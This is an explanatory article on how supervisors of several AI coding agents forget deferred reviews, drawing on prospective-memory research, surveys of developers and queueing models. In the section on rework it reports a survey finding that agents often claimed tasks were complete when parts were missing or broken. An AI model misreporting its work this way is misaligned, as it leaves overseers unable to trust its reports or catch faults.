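# Forgotten pending reviews when one person supervises several AI agents

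## What is a forgotten pending review?

A forgotten pending review is one that a supervisor put off and meant to come back to, but did not because she failed to remember it at the right moment. The supervisor is the person who assigns work to AI agents and is responsible for reviewing it. An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, for instance by editing files and running commands, and may stop to ask a person for a decision. A supervisor with several agents cannot review everything as soon as it comes up, so she has to put some reviews off. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something later. Most of what they know about it comes from laboratories, cockpits and hospitals, and very little from work with AI agents.

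Suppose a software developer supervises three coding agents. At 14:20 agent A stops and asks permission to run a database migration, a command that changes the structure of stored data. While she is reading the request, agent B reports that it has finished a refactoring (a reorganisation of existing code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) and asks a short question. Agent C is running a long test, which she plans to check at 15:00. She puts off A's request to answer B's question, then decides to check the refactoring "in a minute". She now has three simple things to remember.

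People who supervise several agents often run three at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers for *ParallelPilot*, and 8 of them said they usually ran three coding sessions at the same time. The researchers recruited experienced users of parallel sessions from their own research organisation, so the figure describes heavy users. Even these developers had failed to notice when an agent stalled or needed input, and had lost track of which session was working on which feature.

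Each of the developer's three obligations is a pending review, meaning an approval, check or follow-up on agent work that she owes and has not yet done. Agent A needs her approval before it runs the migration, and it will wait until she decides unless the system has a rule for unanswered requests. Agent B's refactoring needs a check. The code already exists, so a colleague could start building on it before she has read it. Agent C needs a follow-up, which means returning to unfinished work to check its progress.

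People treat these obligations differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about code review and action approval separately. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference too small to count as reliable. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and found that they distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, they turned to other agents or to something unrelated. To follow up, a supervisor has to interrupt whatever she started during the wait.

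A deferral is her decision to do a review later instead of now. If she never does the review and nobody decides to cancel it, the review is dropped. She may also forget a review and remember it later. If she remembers the migration at 17:00, the harm is that an agent has been idle since 14:20.

### Remembering to come back

In *Remembrance of Things Future*, Dismukes defines prospective memory as forming an intention to act later and then remembering it at the appropriate time without an explicit prompt. The missing prompt separates it from most other remembering. An exam question prompts a student to search her memory, but nothing prompts a supervisor absorbed in B's code to remember A.

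Gonen-Yaacovi and Burgess (2012) list further features of such tasks: the person cannot act on the intention immediately, must act in a particular circumstance, and does something else in the meantime. The developer's situation fits this description, except that she could have answered A immediately and created the memory task herself by deferring a simple decision.

Dismukes divides the process into the three stages common to all memory: encoding, retention and retrieval. Martin, Kliegel and McDaniel, in *The involvement of executive functions in prospective memory performance of adults*, distinguish four phases, from forming the intention to executing it. A finer division into six stages is useful for a supervisor, because a review can go wrong at each one. B's refactoring is the example.

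1. Forming the intention. She decides to check the refactoring "in a minute", which settles what she will do and leaves the moment vague.
2. Holding it during an ongoing task. The ongoing task is the work that occupies her between forming the intention and the moment to act on it, here perhaps a bug report from a colleague. The time between the two is the retention interval, and for most of it she is not thinking about B at all.
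3. Noticing the moment. The intention has to come back to mind while she is busy with the bug.
4. Recalling what to do. She has to remember that it was B's work she wanted to check, and what in it had worried her.
5. Doing it. She opens the changed code and reads it.
6. Recording it as done. She registers, in her head or in a tool, that the check is complete. Without that step she may check the code twice, or take a check that she only began for a finished one.

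According to Dismukes, people most often fail to notice the moment to act on an intention. Less often, they remember that they meant to do something but not what it was. Everyday intentions tend to be simple, such as buying milk on the way home, while a supervisor's may involve a particular agent, file and doubt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding. Supervisors may therefore forget what they meant to do more often than people do in everyday life, though this is an inference.

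A cue marks the moment to act, and there are two basic types. An event-based cue is something that happens, such as an agent's report that it has finished. If the developer decides to return to A as soon as she has answered B, sending the answer is her event-based cue. A time-based cue is a clock time or an elapsed time. Her plan to look at C at 15:00 depends on a time-based cue, and nothing on her screen has to change at that time.

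In *Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues used both types in the laboratory. Participants had to perform an action every ten minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. The developer's "in a minute" is hardly a cue of either type, because she does not mean sixty seconds and has not tied the check to any event. B's report was a good event-based cue, but she deferred the check instead of acting on it. Whether events work better than clock times is a question for experiments, but a review with neither depends on the person remembering it unprompted.

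### From the laboratory to skilled work

Only a few papers on prospective memory appeared before *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced a laboratory task that made the subject easy to study. Participants worked on a short-term memory task at a computer and also had to press a particular key whenever a target word appeared ("rake", according to *Prospective Memory*). The key press represents the deferred action, and the memory task keeps the participant busy in the meantime.

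Einstein and McDaniel tested whether older people find this especially hard in two experiments and found no age deficit. The older participants did worse on ordinary memory tests, but scores on those tests had no reliable relation to remembering the key press. This suggests that being good at recalling facts does not make a person good at remembering to act. External aids and unfamiliar target words both helped participants remember the key press.

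In later studies with variants of the task, participants missed the target on some or many trials. They still remembered the instruction, and when questioned afterwards they had little difficulty telling the experimenter what they should have done and when. This result describes the forgotten review rather well.

The percentages from such experiments do not apply to agent supervision. Participants receive a precise instruction from someone else, usually have a single ongoing task, and meet the first target after about five to ten minutes. Our developer gives herself loose instructions and has to remember several at once. The distinction between losing an intention from memory and failing to think of it in time still applies.

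Dismukes and his colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center studied prospective memory in skilled work. Dismukes recounts in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* that one of the group sat in the cockpit on 60 normal flights by 36 crews and took notes. The group also sampled a fifth of the reports that airline pilots had sent to a voluntary safety database over twelve months. They could clearly identify a memory failure in 75 of these reports, and all but one were failures of prospective memory. Dismukes does not take this as proof that pilots rarely forget facts, because filing a report gives a pilot some immunity, which is a reason to report the errors that could get them into trouble.

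The group used this work to identify five situations in which a pilot must remember to act: one-off tasks, habitual steps, an unusual action in place of a habitual one, the return to an interrupted task, and the monitoring of one task while doing another. Several of these have close counterparts in agent supervision. The developer stopped halfway through A's request, so it is an interrupted task. Looking in on C is monitoring. If she always reads a refactoring before merging it into the shared code, checking B's work is a habitual step that she has moved out of its usual place.

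Not every psychologist would apply the term prospective memory to all of these cases. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, as Dismukes reports, reserve it for cases in which a person forms an explicit, one-off intention to do a delayed task. A's request might not meet their definition, since the developer may have turned to B without forming any intention about A. Dismukes prefers the wider usage because people in all these situations think of themselves as having forgotten. The wider usage also suits agent supervision, because the migration stays blocked whether or not she formed an intention to return to it.

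### Four cases that resemble forgetting in a log

Suppose a colleague reads the agents' logs that evening. A's log contains an unanswered request for permission, and B's contains a finished refactoring with no comment on the code. The supervisor may have forgotten both, in which case the remedy would be a better cue, a visible list or a reminder to bring the intention back to mind in time. But four other explanations fit the same entries, and in those cases such a remedy would do little or nothing.

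The developer may never have noticed the request, perhaps because it appeared in a window behind the one she was using. In that case she never formed an intention to review it, so she had nothing to forget. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, 11 of whom switched to other work while an agent ran. One participant missed the end of a run despite watching for it, and said that this happened "all the time". The remedy is a more conspicuous signal when the request arrives. A personal to-do list is useless here because she cannot write down a request she has not seen.

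She may have chosen to skip the review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who admitted that they scrutinised work less when building new software from scratch; one was content to let the agent "run wild". If our developer judged B's refactoring harmless and left it unread, she may have judged poorly, but she didn't forget the review. A reminder would only return her to a question she has already settled. The process lacks a way to record the cancellation and a rule about which reviews a supervisor may waive on her own.

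The supervisor may instead have done the review carelessly, scrolling through the list of changed lines and closing it, which the log doesn't record. If she approved A's migration this way, the log would contain an answer, unlike after a forgotten review, but the entry would look the same as a careful approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. A reminder would help little here, because the supervisor did come back to the review. The review itself has to become easier to do well, for example through smaller changes. Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, though the survey cannot establish that the inspection was the reason.

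Managers can easily mistake forgetting for this kind of carelessness. *When We Forget to Remember*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Dismukes's work, warns that lapses by skilled professionals may not reflect carelessness or a lack of skill.

Finally, she may wrongly believe that she has done the review. For example, she reads half of A's request before B interrupts her, and an hour later she remembers reading it and assumes that she answered. Dismukes speculates that pilots who remember starting a task may believe they finished it, and that they may confuse one occasion of a routine task with the many earlier ones. If he is right, a supervisor who answers dozens of similar requests a day could easily make the same mistake. She would dismiss a general reminder to review A's work because she believes she already has, so she needs a display showing that this particular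 request is still open.

Logs can also contain decisions that nobody made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that runs an agent's tools and passes its requests to a person. If a harness shuts down with a request still open, it may record "cancel", which the agent treats as a refusal. A person who approves from a notification can also approve a request they never saw. Many teams may have no log at all, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agent actions.

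A log could tell these histories apart only if it recorded when the request appeared on her screen, when she opened it, any deferral or cancellation, and what she looked at before deciding. Even then, it could not always separate forgetting from a false belief that the review was complete, because both can leave a request that she opened and never answered. Somebody would have to ask her which it was while she still remembered.

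## How do pending reviews build up when one person supervises several agents?

Pending reviews build up when agents produce them faster than the supervisor can do them, or when she has time but does not know that an agent needs her. Researchers who study the control of robots and drones have developed formulas for both cases, which fit AI agents with a few changes. It is harder to say how often either happens to people who supervise AI agents, because the evidence comes from interviews, a survey and short laboratory sessions.

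### How many agents one person can serve

In robotics, "fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can control. Crandall and Cummings, in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, list it among the basic questions about such teams. The usual formula comes from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich and uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working again.

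fan-out = 1 + NT / IT

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes and then stops for a 3-minute review. While it works, the supervisor can review four other agents, so she can supervise at most five (a fan-out of 5). To reach that maximum, she would have to be busy every minute, and each agent would have to stop exactly when she finished reviewing the one before.

Fan-out falls quickly when agents need attention sooner. Pu and colleagues recorded a median wait of 76 seconds when people used an agent normally. If an agent ran for 76 seconds and then needed a minute of attention, fan-out would be about 2.3.

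The formula leaves out the time that a robot spends waiting for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this time matters when predicting how many unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) one person can control, partly because a wait could lead to a system failure. Waiting time (WT) can go into the formula next to interaction time:

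fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

If the coding agents wait an average of 3 minutes for the supervisor, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. This is a rough guide to how many agents she can run before too much of their time is wasted. It does not mean that three agents fill her day, because a waiting agent takes up none of her time.

Waits have different causes, and course slides from MIT show Cummings and Mitchell's results separately for three of them. Applied to the developer in the example, they look like this:

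- **Interaction:** agent A stands idle while she reads its request and makes up her mind about the migration.
- **Queue:** she knows that A needs her, but she is still answering B.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** A has asked for permission and she does not know that it is waiting.

In a simulation with identical, independent UAVs, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness was the main source of the delays. They also looked at a highly automated system managed by exception, where the operator steps in only when something needs correcting. Queues and interactions should be short in such a system, but waits from lost situation awareness alone still cut the number of vehicles by 36%. Applied to a fan-out of 5, these reductions would leave about 1.7 and 3.2 agents.

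These figures count both forgotten requests and requests the operator never noticed as lost awareness. The developer saw A's request at 14:20 and decided to answer B first, so A was waiting in her queue. If she then finishes with B and starts on a colleague's bug report without thinking of A, the cause of the delay changes to lost awareness, even though she noticed the request when it arrived. A request she never saw would be classified the same way. The simulation therefore supports the view that operators can lose more capacity by not knowing a request is waiting than by being busy, but it can't show how much of that loss comes from forgetting.

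Unlike the simulated vehicles, coding agents also often depend on each other. In Long and colleagues' study of the ParallelPilot tool, 14 of the 16 developers had run into overlapping or conflicting edits by parallel agents before the study. A late review of one agent's work can therefore hold up another agent or leave it building on code that will change.

### Three agents, then a fourth

Fan-out doesn't measure how long a review waits, but a queueing model can estimate it. The simplest model with random arrivals, called M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random moments, that the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, and that one person handles them all. In this example, three agents each raise a review every 12 minutes on average and keep working whether or not anyone has answered. Each review takes 3 minutes on average.

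Together the agents raise 0.25 reviews a minute. The supervisor can do one every 3 minutes, or 0.333 a minute, so she is busy 75% of the time. The average time from the moment a review falls due to the moment she completes it is

1 / (0.333 − 0.25) = 12 minutes

Three of the 12 minutes go on the review itself and nine on waiting. Although she is free a quarter of the time, requests wait because two or three arrive close together and she needs the following quiet spell to catch up. If a request came exactly every 4 minutes and each review took exactly 3, no request would wait.

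On average, three reviews are open at any moment, including the one she is doing. Five or more are open nearly a quarter of the time. She has to remember every open review except the current one, or have a tool keep track of it for her.

A fourth agent brings the load to 0.333 reviews a minute, the most she can handle. She has no spare time left to catch up, so the average wait would grow without limit if she worked indefinitely. If she starts at nine with nothing pending, the expected backlog after eight hours is about 14 reviews. With a fifth agent, the backlog grows by five reviews an hour, reaching about 40 by the end of the day.

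The step from three agents to four looks abrupt, but a supervisor with three agents can reach the same point if, for example, each review takes longer. If she spends an extra 30 seconds per review working out what the agent was doing, the average time rises from 12 minutes to 28. With an extra minute per review, three agents keep her busy 100% of the time.

That minute is plausible, since 15 of the 16 developers in the study by Long and colleagues had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions, and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. The researchers had interviewed 14 developers beforehand, and one said that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in an earlier one.

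Rework has a similar effect. Park and colleagues describe a loop in which a developer reviews an agent's work, tells it to fix any fault she finds and later reviews the result, until she is satisfied. If one review in four sends the agent back, three agents create as many reviews as four would without rework. Such faults are common. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

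The 3-minute review reflects a choice about what to read, because nobody can read everything. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, whereas an average adult reads about 5, so reading a single agent's complete output takes six to nine times as long as the agent needs to write it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

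A supervisor under this pressure can shorten the queue by reviewing less carefully. If she supervises four agents and cuts each review from 3 minutes to 90 seconds, she is busy only half the time and finishes a review 3 minutes after it is requested. Wu and colleagues found that half of their respondents sometimes approved agent code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers were somewhat more likely to report this if they found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions. Both correlations are weak, and the survey cannot show which came first. Still, a short queue is poor evidence that a supervisor is keeping up unless something is also known about the quality of her reviews.

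### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

The queue of pending reviews can grow without limit only if agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are unanswered, and often they don't. An agent that stops at each request can have only one open at a time, so three such agents can have at most three pending reviews. When the supervisor falls behind, requests also slow down, because stopped agents send no new ones.

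The table compares the two cases. In both, an agent works for 12 minutes on average before it raises a review, and the review takes 3 minutes. The agents that stop start their next stretch of work only after the supervisor has finished the review.

| Number of agents | Agents carry on: supervisor busy | Agents carry on: average time to completed review | Agents stop: supervisor busy | Agents stop: average time to completed review |
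|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 min | 20% | 3 min |
| 2 | 50% | 6 min | 38% | 3.6 min |
| 3 | 75% | 12 min | 55% | 4.4 min |
| 4 | 100% | no limit | 69% | 5.4 min |
| 5 | 100%, and falling behind | no limit | 80% | 6.7 min |
| 8 | 100%, and falling behind | no limit | 97% | 12.8 min |

When agents stop work until a review is finished, adding more of them increases idle time gradually, with no sudden jump. With eight agents, each spends about half its time waiting for a review or undergoing one. These figures also assume that the supervisor turns to the next request as soon as she is free. If she forgets a request, the agent that made it may stay idle for the rest of the afternoon, however few agents she supervises.

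Real work mixes the two cases. Agent A waits for an answer about the migration. Agent B has also stopped, but the developer can give it a new task before she has read its refactoring. If she does this all day, B never has more than one task in progress, but the unread refactorings accumulate, as requests do from an agent that carries on. The number of agents therefore limits how many approvals can be pending, but not how many checks.

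She can also raise the limit on approvals by starting more agents, and idle time encourages her to do so. The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues consistently started parallel sessions while waiting for an agent to finish. One described running several sessions to keep "them and myself busy". The most sessions each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who could spread small, isolated issues across 20 sessions in a cloud-based setup. On average, these developers did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions and 49% with a single session.

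A supervisor who fills idle time by adding an agent makes that decision when no agent needs her, but the new agent's requests arrive later, some of them during a cluster. Several developers planned for this by choosing one primary task to follow closely and secondary tasks to check later. This is sensible, but it means they defer reviewing the secondary tasks from the start.

### Missed signals

Interviews by Long and colleagues suggest that developers often don't know about every request. Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, though for some this made the windows so small that details were easy to miss. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch screens to check on it. With either arrangement, developers often missed an update when they turned away, even briefly.

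Developers relied on four signals that an agent might need them: it had finished, it had asked for clarification, it had hit an error, or it was taking unusually long, such as a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten. Requests for clarification and errors needed an immediate response, but developers missed these signals most consistently, and sometimes found an agent still waiting for an answer.

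One possible reason pending reviews build up is that a stopped agent is hard to notice. Developers watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop in a window they were not using. The interviews cannot establish whether this caused the buildup, but they do show that the most urgent signals were not the easiest to see.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs next to a developer's usual coding agents. It has a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on each other, a log of each session, and a dashboard with a card for every agent. When an agent asks a question, reports an error or stays inactive for too long, its card blinks. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to verify the result before the card moves to "Done". This step is useful because it separates the agent's claim to have finished from the developer's acceptance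 of the work.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from a company's research and engineering staff. All had run parallel sessions before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. In a questionnaire before the experiment, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status, and 10 said they had been unsure when to intervene. Each developer then worked for 20 minutes with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes without it, on two small software projects with six tickets (short descriptions of a change to make) each. Half used the tool first.

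The developers rated how well they noticed agents that had finished, stalled or needed input at 6.19 out of 7 with ParallelPilot, compared with 3.63 without it. They also completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran more agents at once, with an average peak of 3.25 instead of 2.31. But their rating of how successfully their interventions redirected an agent rose only from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither that increase nor the gain in their sense of control was statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement, though it was large enough to detect the change in noticing.

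This pattern makes sense if noticing that an agent needs help and knowing how to help it are separate problems. The dashboard helps developers notice requests sooner, but it does much less to shorten the work of finding out what the agent has done and deciding whether it is right. When asked which condition made it easier to verify the agents' output, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. One participant said that with the tool they tended to keep moving forward and were less likely to inspect an agent's work deeply.

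The experiment did not measure forgotten reviews. In both conditions, developers did not have to review code, merge changes or manage pull requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code). The noticing score concerns when an agent changes status, not whether a person returns to a request they put off. The twenty-minute blocks also left little time to forget anything, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that such short blocks may overestimate how well developers keep track of their sessions.

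The missing reviews also affect what the 63% means. Without the tool, the developers completed a ticket every 3.7 minutes. If each ticket had needed a 3-minute review, reviewing would have taken 82% of their time. With the tool, they completed one every 2.2 minutes, and the same reviews would have needed about a third more time than they had. The 3-minute review is hypothetical, and small tickets may need less. But if a tool speeds up the agents and reviewing stays as slow as before, unread code will build up instead of unanswered questions.

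The result also doesn't show how much of the extra throughput came from the dashboard, because Long and colleagues compared the whole package with no package. The better planning, the logs and the blinking cards may each have contributed.

### Leaving an agent and coming back

Whether a supervisor is present when a request arrives depends on what she does while the agent works. Park and colleagues studied 19 developers, who worked on their own tasks with their usual agents for about 40 minutes and then drew diagrams of how they supervise. From the diagrams and their own observations, the researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the files that guide agents in future work.

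A developer may alternate between monitoring and waiting during the same run. One participant read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then read again and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong. When the run ends, the next stage is reviewing.

That transition is shown as an arrow in a diagram, but nobody recorded how long it takes. The developers worked on one prepared task while sharing their screens with the researchers and thinking aloud, and few people would leave and forget the agent under those conditions. The framework is good evidence that developers regard leaving an agent as a normal part of supervision, but it doesn't measure how often they return late.

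Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussion threads from developer forums on Reddit, where people described longer absences. Some put more effort into the initial plan so that they could stop watching, and one reported that agents could then run "for days without interruption". Another had set up monitors to detect stuck agents. With longer runs, the supervisor returns less often, which ought to reduce her load, but she must remember each return for longer and will find more work waiting.

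Very short runs cause a different problem, because someone who expects to wait five seconds has no reason to set an alarm or write a note. Pu and colleagues interviewed people who could not predict how long an agent would take; one said it might be five seconds or an hour. Ten of the 12 interviewees often stayed to watch, mostly to catch errors, and many of them felt that this wasted their time. Others left for a moment and got absorbed in something else for longer than they intended.

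In the experiment that followed, 16 people made short videos or built small web applications with an agent. Pu and colleagues logged when each person left the agent's browser tab. When participants worked in the ordinary way, they left during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. They texted a partner, caught up on email, looked at lunch menus or answered a manager's questions. Half of the waits lasted no more than 76 seconds, so a wait need not be long for someone to leave the agent.

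Returning to the agent was also an interruption. Six of the 16 participants described having to break off from the side task because the agent might have stalled or might need something. One complained of "constantly checking". Pu and colleagues conclude that a person who leaves an agent has to keep an eye on both tasks, whereas in the usual account of interruptions, people switch to another task and later switch back. Participants used one agent at a time in the study, but four said they ran several outside it.

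The researchers also built Sidecar, a chat panel next to the agent where people could ask questions and prepare their next instructions during a run. Participants using Sidecar left during only 7 of 63 waits, and said they noticed when the agent finished because they were still on the same page. However, median ratings of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Staying with one agent is also a poor fit for someone supervising three, since they can't attend to B and C while using A's panel.

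In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 57% of the 203 respondents said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. This does not contradict the evidence that people leave, because the question was not about any particular wait, and a person may watch some runs and leave during others. But watching works less well with each added agent, since a person can read only one stream of output at a time.

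The alternative is to let the agent ask for her attention, and many developers want agents to do this more often. In the same survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted pauses over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Wanting check-ins is reasonable after a bad experience, but each one adds a pending review, and in the queue of three agents, a third more requests is enough to remove all of the supervisor's free time.

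## Why do people forget a review they meant to do?

A supervisor who forgets a review probably still knows she has to do it, but does not think of it when she could act on it. Psychologists disagree about what brings an intention to mind, and especially about how much attention this takes. Their experiments tested students on word puzzles, quick judgement tasks and a simulated air traffic display, so applying the results to supervising AI agents is an inference throughout this section.

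### Attention, cues and habits

Suppose the developer puts off A's request until she has fixed a colleague's bug. According to the psychologist Rebekah Smith's preparatory attention account, she will remember the request only if she keeps some attention on her intention to answer it while she works. She has to stay ready to recognise the moment to act, even when she is not thinking about A, and this readiness uses the same limited capacity as debugging. If the account is right, she will debug more slowly or less accurately while the review is pending, and she will be most likely to forget the review when the bug is hard.

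Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein agree that people sometimes monitor for the right moment, but their multiprocess account holds that some cues bring an intention to mind without monitoring. This works best when the cue is distinctive, when the person has linked it closely to the action, or when she has to look at it anyway. If the bug leads the developer into a file that B has just refactored, the file may remind her to check B's work. She has to watch for the cue if it is only a dot that stops blinking in another window.

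A later version, the dynamic multiprocess view, combines the two processes. *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019) describes how something in the surroundings can remind a person that a task is pending, and she then starts to watch for the moment to do it. She is less likely to watch once she leaves the setting she associates with the task. A glance at A's window might start the developer watching for a chance to answer, but she would have little reason to watch during an hour in the bug tracker.

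The decision-control model of Luke Strickland, Shayne Loft and colleagues describes how a person comes to make either her usual response or the one she intended. In the model, evidence for both responses builds up in parallel, and she makes whichever one reaches its threshold first. She can make the intended response more likely by requiring more evidence for the usual one, which slows her down. Recognising the cue can also make the intended response more likely, because it suppresses the usual one.

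Suppose the developer intends to check the backup before she approves A's next migration. When the request appears, her habit of clicking "approve" competes with that intention, and the faster she works, the more likely the habit is to win. The model is less useful for explaining the request she put off at 14:20. While she is debugging, nothing on her screen calls for a response to A, so there is no race between habit and intention.

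One way to compare the accounts is to measure how much a pending intention harms other work. Smith expects some harm whenever people remember the intention. McDaniel and Einstein expect little or none when a good cue reminds them. Strickland and Loft can explain slower responses as caution, without assuming that the person has too little attention to spare.

### How an intention fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, asked how a person gets back to a goal she has set aside. Earlier theories often gave goals a special store in which they waited, intact and in order. Altmann and Trafton treat a goal as an ordinary memory that decays and competes with others. Each goal has a level of activation, and when a person asks herself what she was doing, she retrieves the most active one. The activation is

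m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times she has retrieved the goal, and T is the number of seconds since she formed it. While she concentrates on the goal, she can retrieve it about ten times a second, so n rises quickly. When she turns to other work, n stops rising but T keeps growing.

Suppose the developer repeats "answer A about the migration" to herself three times, spending half a second on each repetition. That makes 15 retrievals in 1.5 seconds:

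m = ln(15 / √1.5) = 2.51

She then works on the bug for ten minutes without thinking of A:

m = ln(15 / √600) = −0.49

In the simplest version of the model, a person can't retrieve a goal whose activation is below zero unless something raises it. The activation of her goal falls below zero after 225 seconds, a little under four minutes. To keep it above zero for ten minutes, she would have needed 25 retrievals, or one more second of attention at the start.

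That second would not be enough to make her remember, because A's request also has to compete with newer goals. Suppose that at 14:29 she decides to rewrite a faulty function and retrieves this goal 15 times too. At 14:30 its activation is ln(15 / √60) = 0.66, which is 1.15 above that of A's request. Activation fluctuates at random, so A's request will occasionally be the more active of the two, but it would have needed about 47 retrievals to match the newer goal on average. A goal rehearsed that heavily goes on competing with others after she has dealt with it.

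The short equation assumes she spreads her thoughts of A evenly over the ten minutes. In the example she has them all at the start, so the full equation would put A's request lower, at about −1.18. The newer goal drops by the same amount, so the gap stays at 1.15. All these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and form a new goal roughly every seven seconds.

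In the model, only a cue can reliably bring an old goal back. The person has to attend to the cue and the goal together before she leaves the goal, then attend to the cue again when it is time to return. If the developer looks at A's window while she decides to come back to it, she can link the window to that goal, and seeing the window later will raise the goal's activation. If B's report interrupts her in the middle of a sentence, she may never make the link. Altmann and Trafton therefore expected a great deal to depend on the short interval between an alert and the interruption, such as the few seconds a phone rings before anyone answers it.

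Other experiments support the role of time. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle. The longer a goal had been suspended, the more time people took to retrieve it, and complex interruptions slowed them more than simple ones. These experiments measured how quickly people resumed a task they knew they had to resume, but it often does not occur to a supervisor to resume at all.

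*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the theory to that problem. In its model, a cue linked to many memories passes less activation to each. The paper applied the model to Einstein and McDaniel's 1990 experiment, in which younger participants responded to 83% of the unfamiliar target words and 28% of the familiar ones, and older participants to 94% and 36%. A familiar word such as "rake" brings many other things to mind, so it activates the instruction to press a key less strongly. If the same holds for agents, a "needs approval" badge that the developer has seen hundreds of times is a poor cue for reviewing one particular migration.

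### Forgetting within a minute

Ten minutes is much longer than the delays in the best-known experiments on deferred actions. *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 2003) asked students to hold a single intention for 5, 15 or 40 seconds. The students worked through a series of one-minute tasks, such as trivia questions and arithmetic. Now and then the screen turned red, which meant they should press the slash key, but not until the next task began.

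In pilot sessions, some students crossed their fingers to remind themselves. The researchers stopped this by having participants press buttons on an unconnected box with every answer.

Half of the 40 participants in the first experiment also listened for pairs of odd numbers in a stream of digits while they held the intention. They forgot to press the key 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the other half. Forgetting did not increase significantly between 5 and 40 seconds in either group. Afterwards, every participant could say what the red screen had meant.

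On some of the 40-second trials, the students left the screen when a message appeared and compared line drawings in a paper folder for 15 seconds before returning. This interruption raised forgetting from 10% to 42% in the group without the digits, but only from 25% to 30% in the group with them. The percentages are imprecise because each student had only two interrupted trials, but Einstein and colleagues report the same effect in two further experiments, with interruptions as short as ten seconds.

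The researchers concluded that people refresh an intention from time to time, when the work allows it. They had considered two other possibilities. If holding one intention took almost no attention, the digits should have done no harm. If it took more attention than anyone could spare, the digits should again have made no difference, and people should have forgotten more as the delay grew. The results matched neither prediction. In a questionnaire, 75% of the students without the digits said they had tried to rehearse the intention, compared with 40% of those with them.

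Refreshing would also explain why students forgot no more after 40 seconds than after 5. Without rehearsal, the activation equation predicts that activation should fall by about 1.04 between 5 and 40 seconds, which is nearly as large as the gap between the old and new goals in the developer's case. The equation fits this result only if students kept thinking of the slash key, because each thought raises n.

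Holding the intention also made the students worse at their other work. In the second experiment, 40 participants answered 62% of the items in a category task correctly without an intention to remember and 55% with one. In the third, with 48 participants, the figures were 71% and 62%. Smith's account predicts such a drop. McDaniel and Einstein's account also allows for it, since the start of a new task is a weak cue for pressing a slash key.

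Both experiments also tested ways to improve memory, but neither found an improvement. Students who were warned about forgetting and told to keep rehearsing pressed the key 76% of the time, compared with 84% for those without the advice. Students given six seconds to imagine the task changing and themselves pressing the key pressed it 81% of the time, compared with 85% for their comparison group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. These results give little reason to think a supervisor would remember more reviews by telling herself to try harder.

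### Breaks and changes of task

If people refresh an intention whenever the work allows it, a pause should help them remember it. Finstad, Bink and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Breaks and Task Switches in Prospective Memory*. Students rated or compared words on a screen and had to press a key whenever one of four target words appeared.

In the first experiment, 83 students had an eight-second break before each block of trials. Half saw a blank screen and responded to 60% of the target words. The others saw a line telling them to remember what to do if a target word appeared, and responded to 75%. The students with a blank screen had just as much time to remind themselves, but apparently did not make full use of it.

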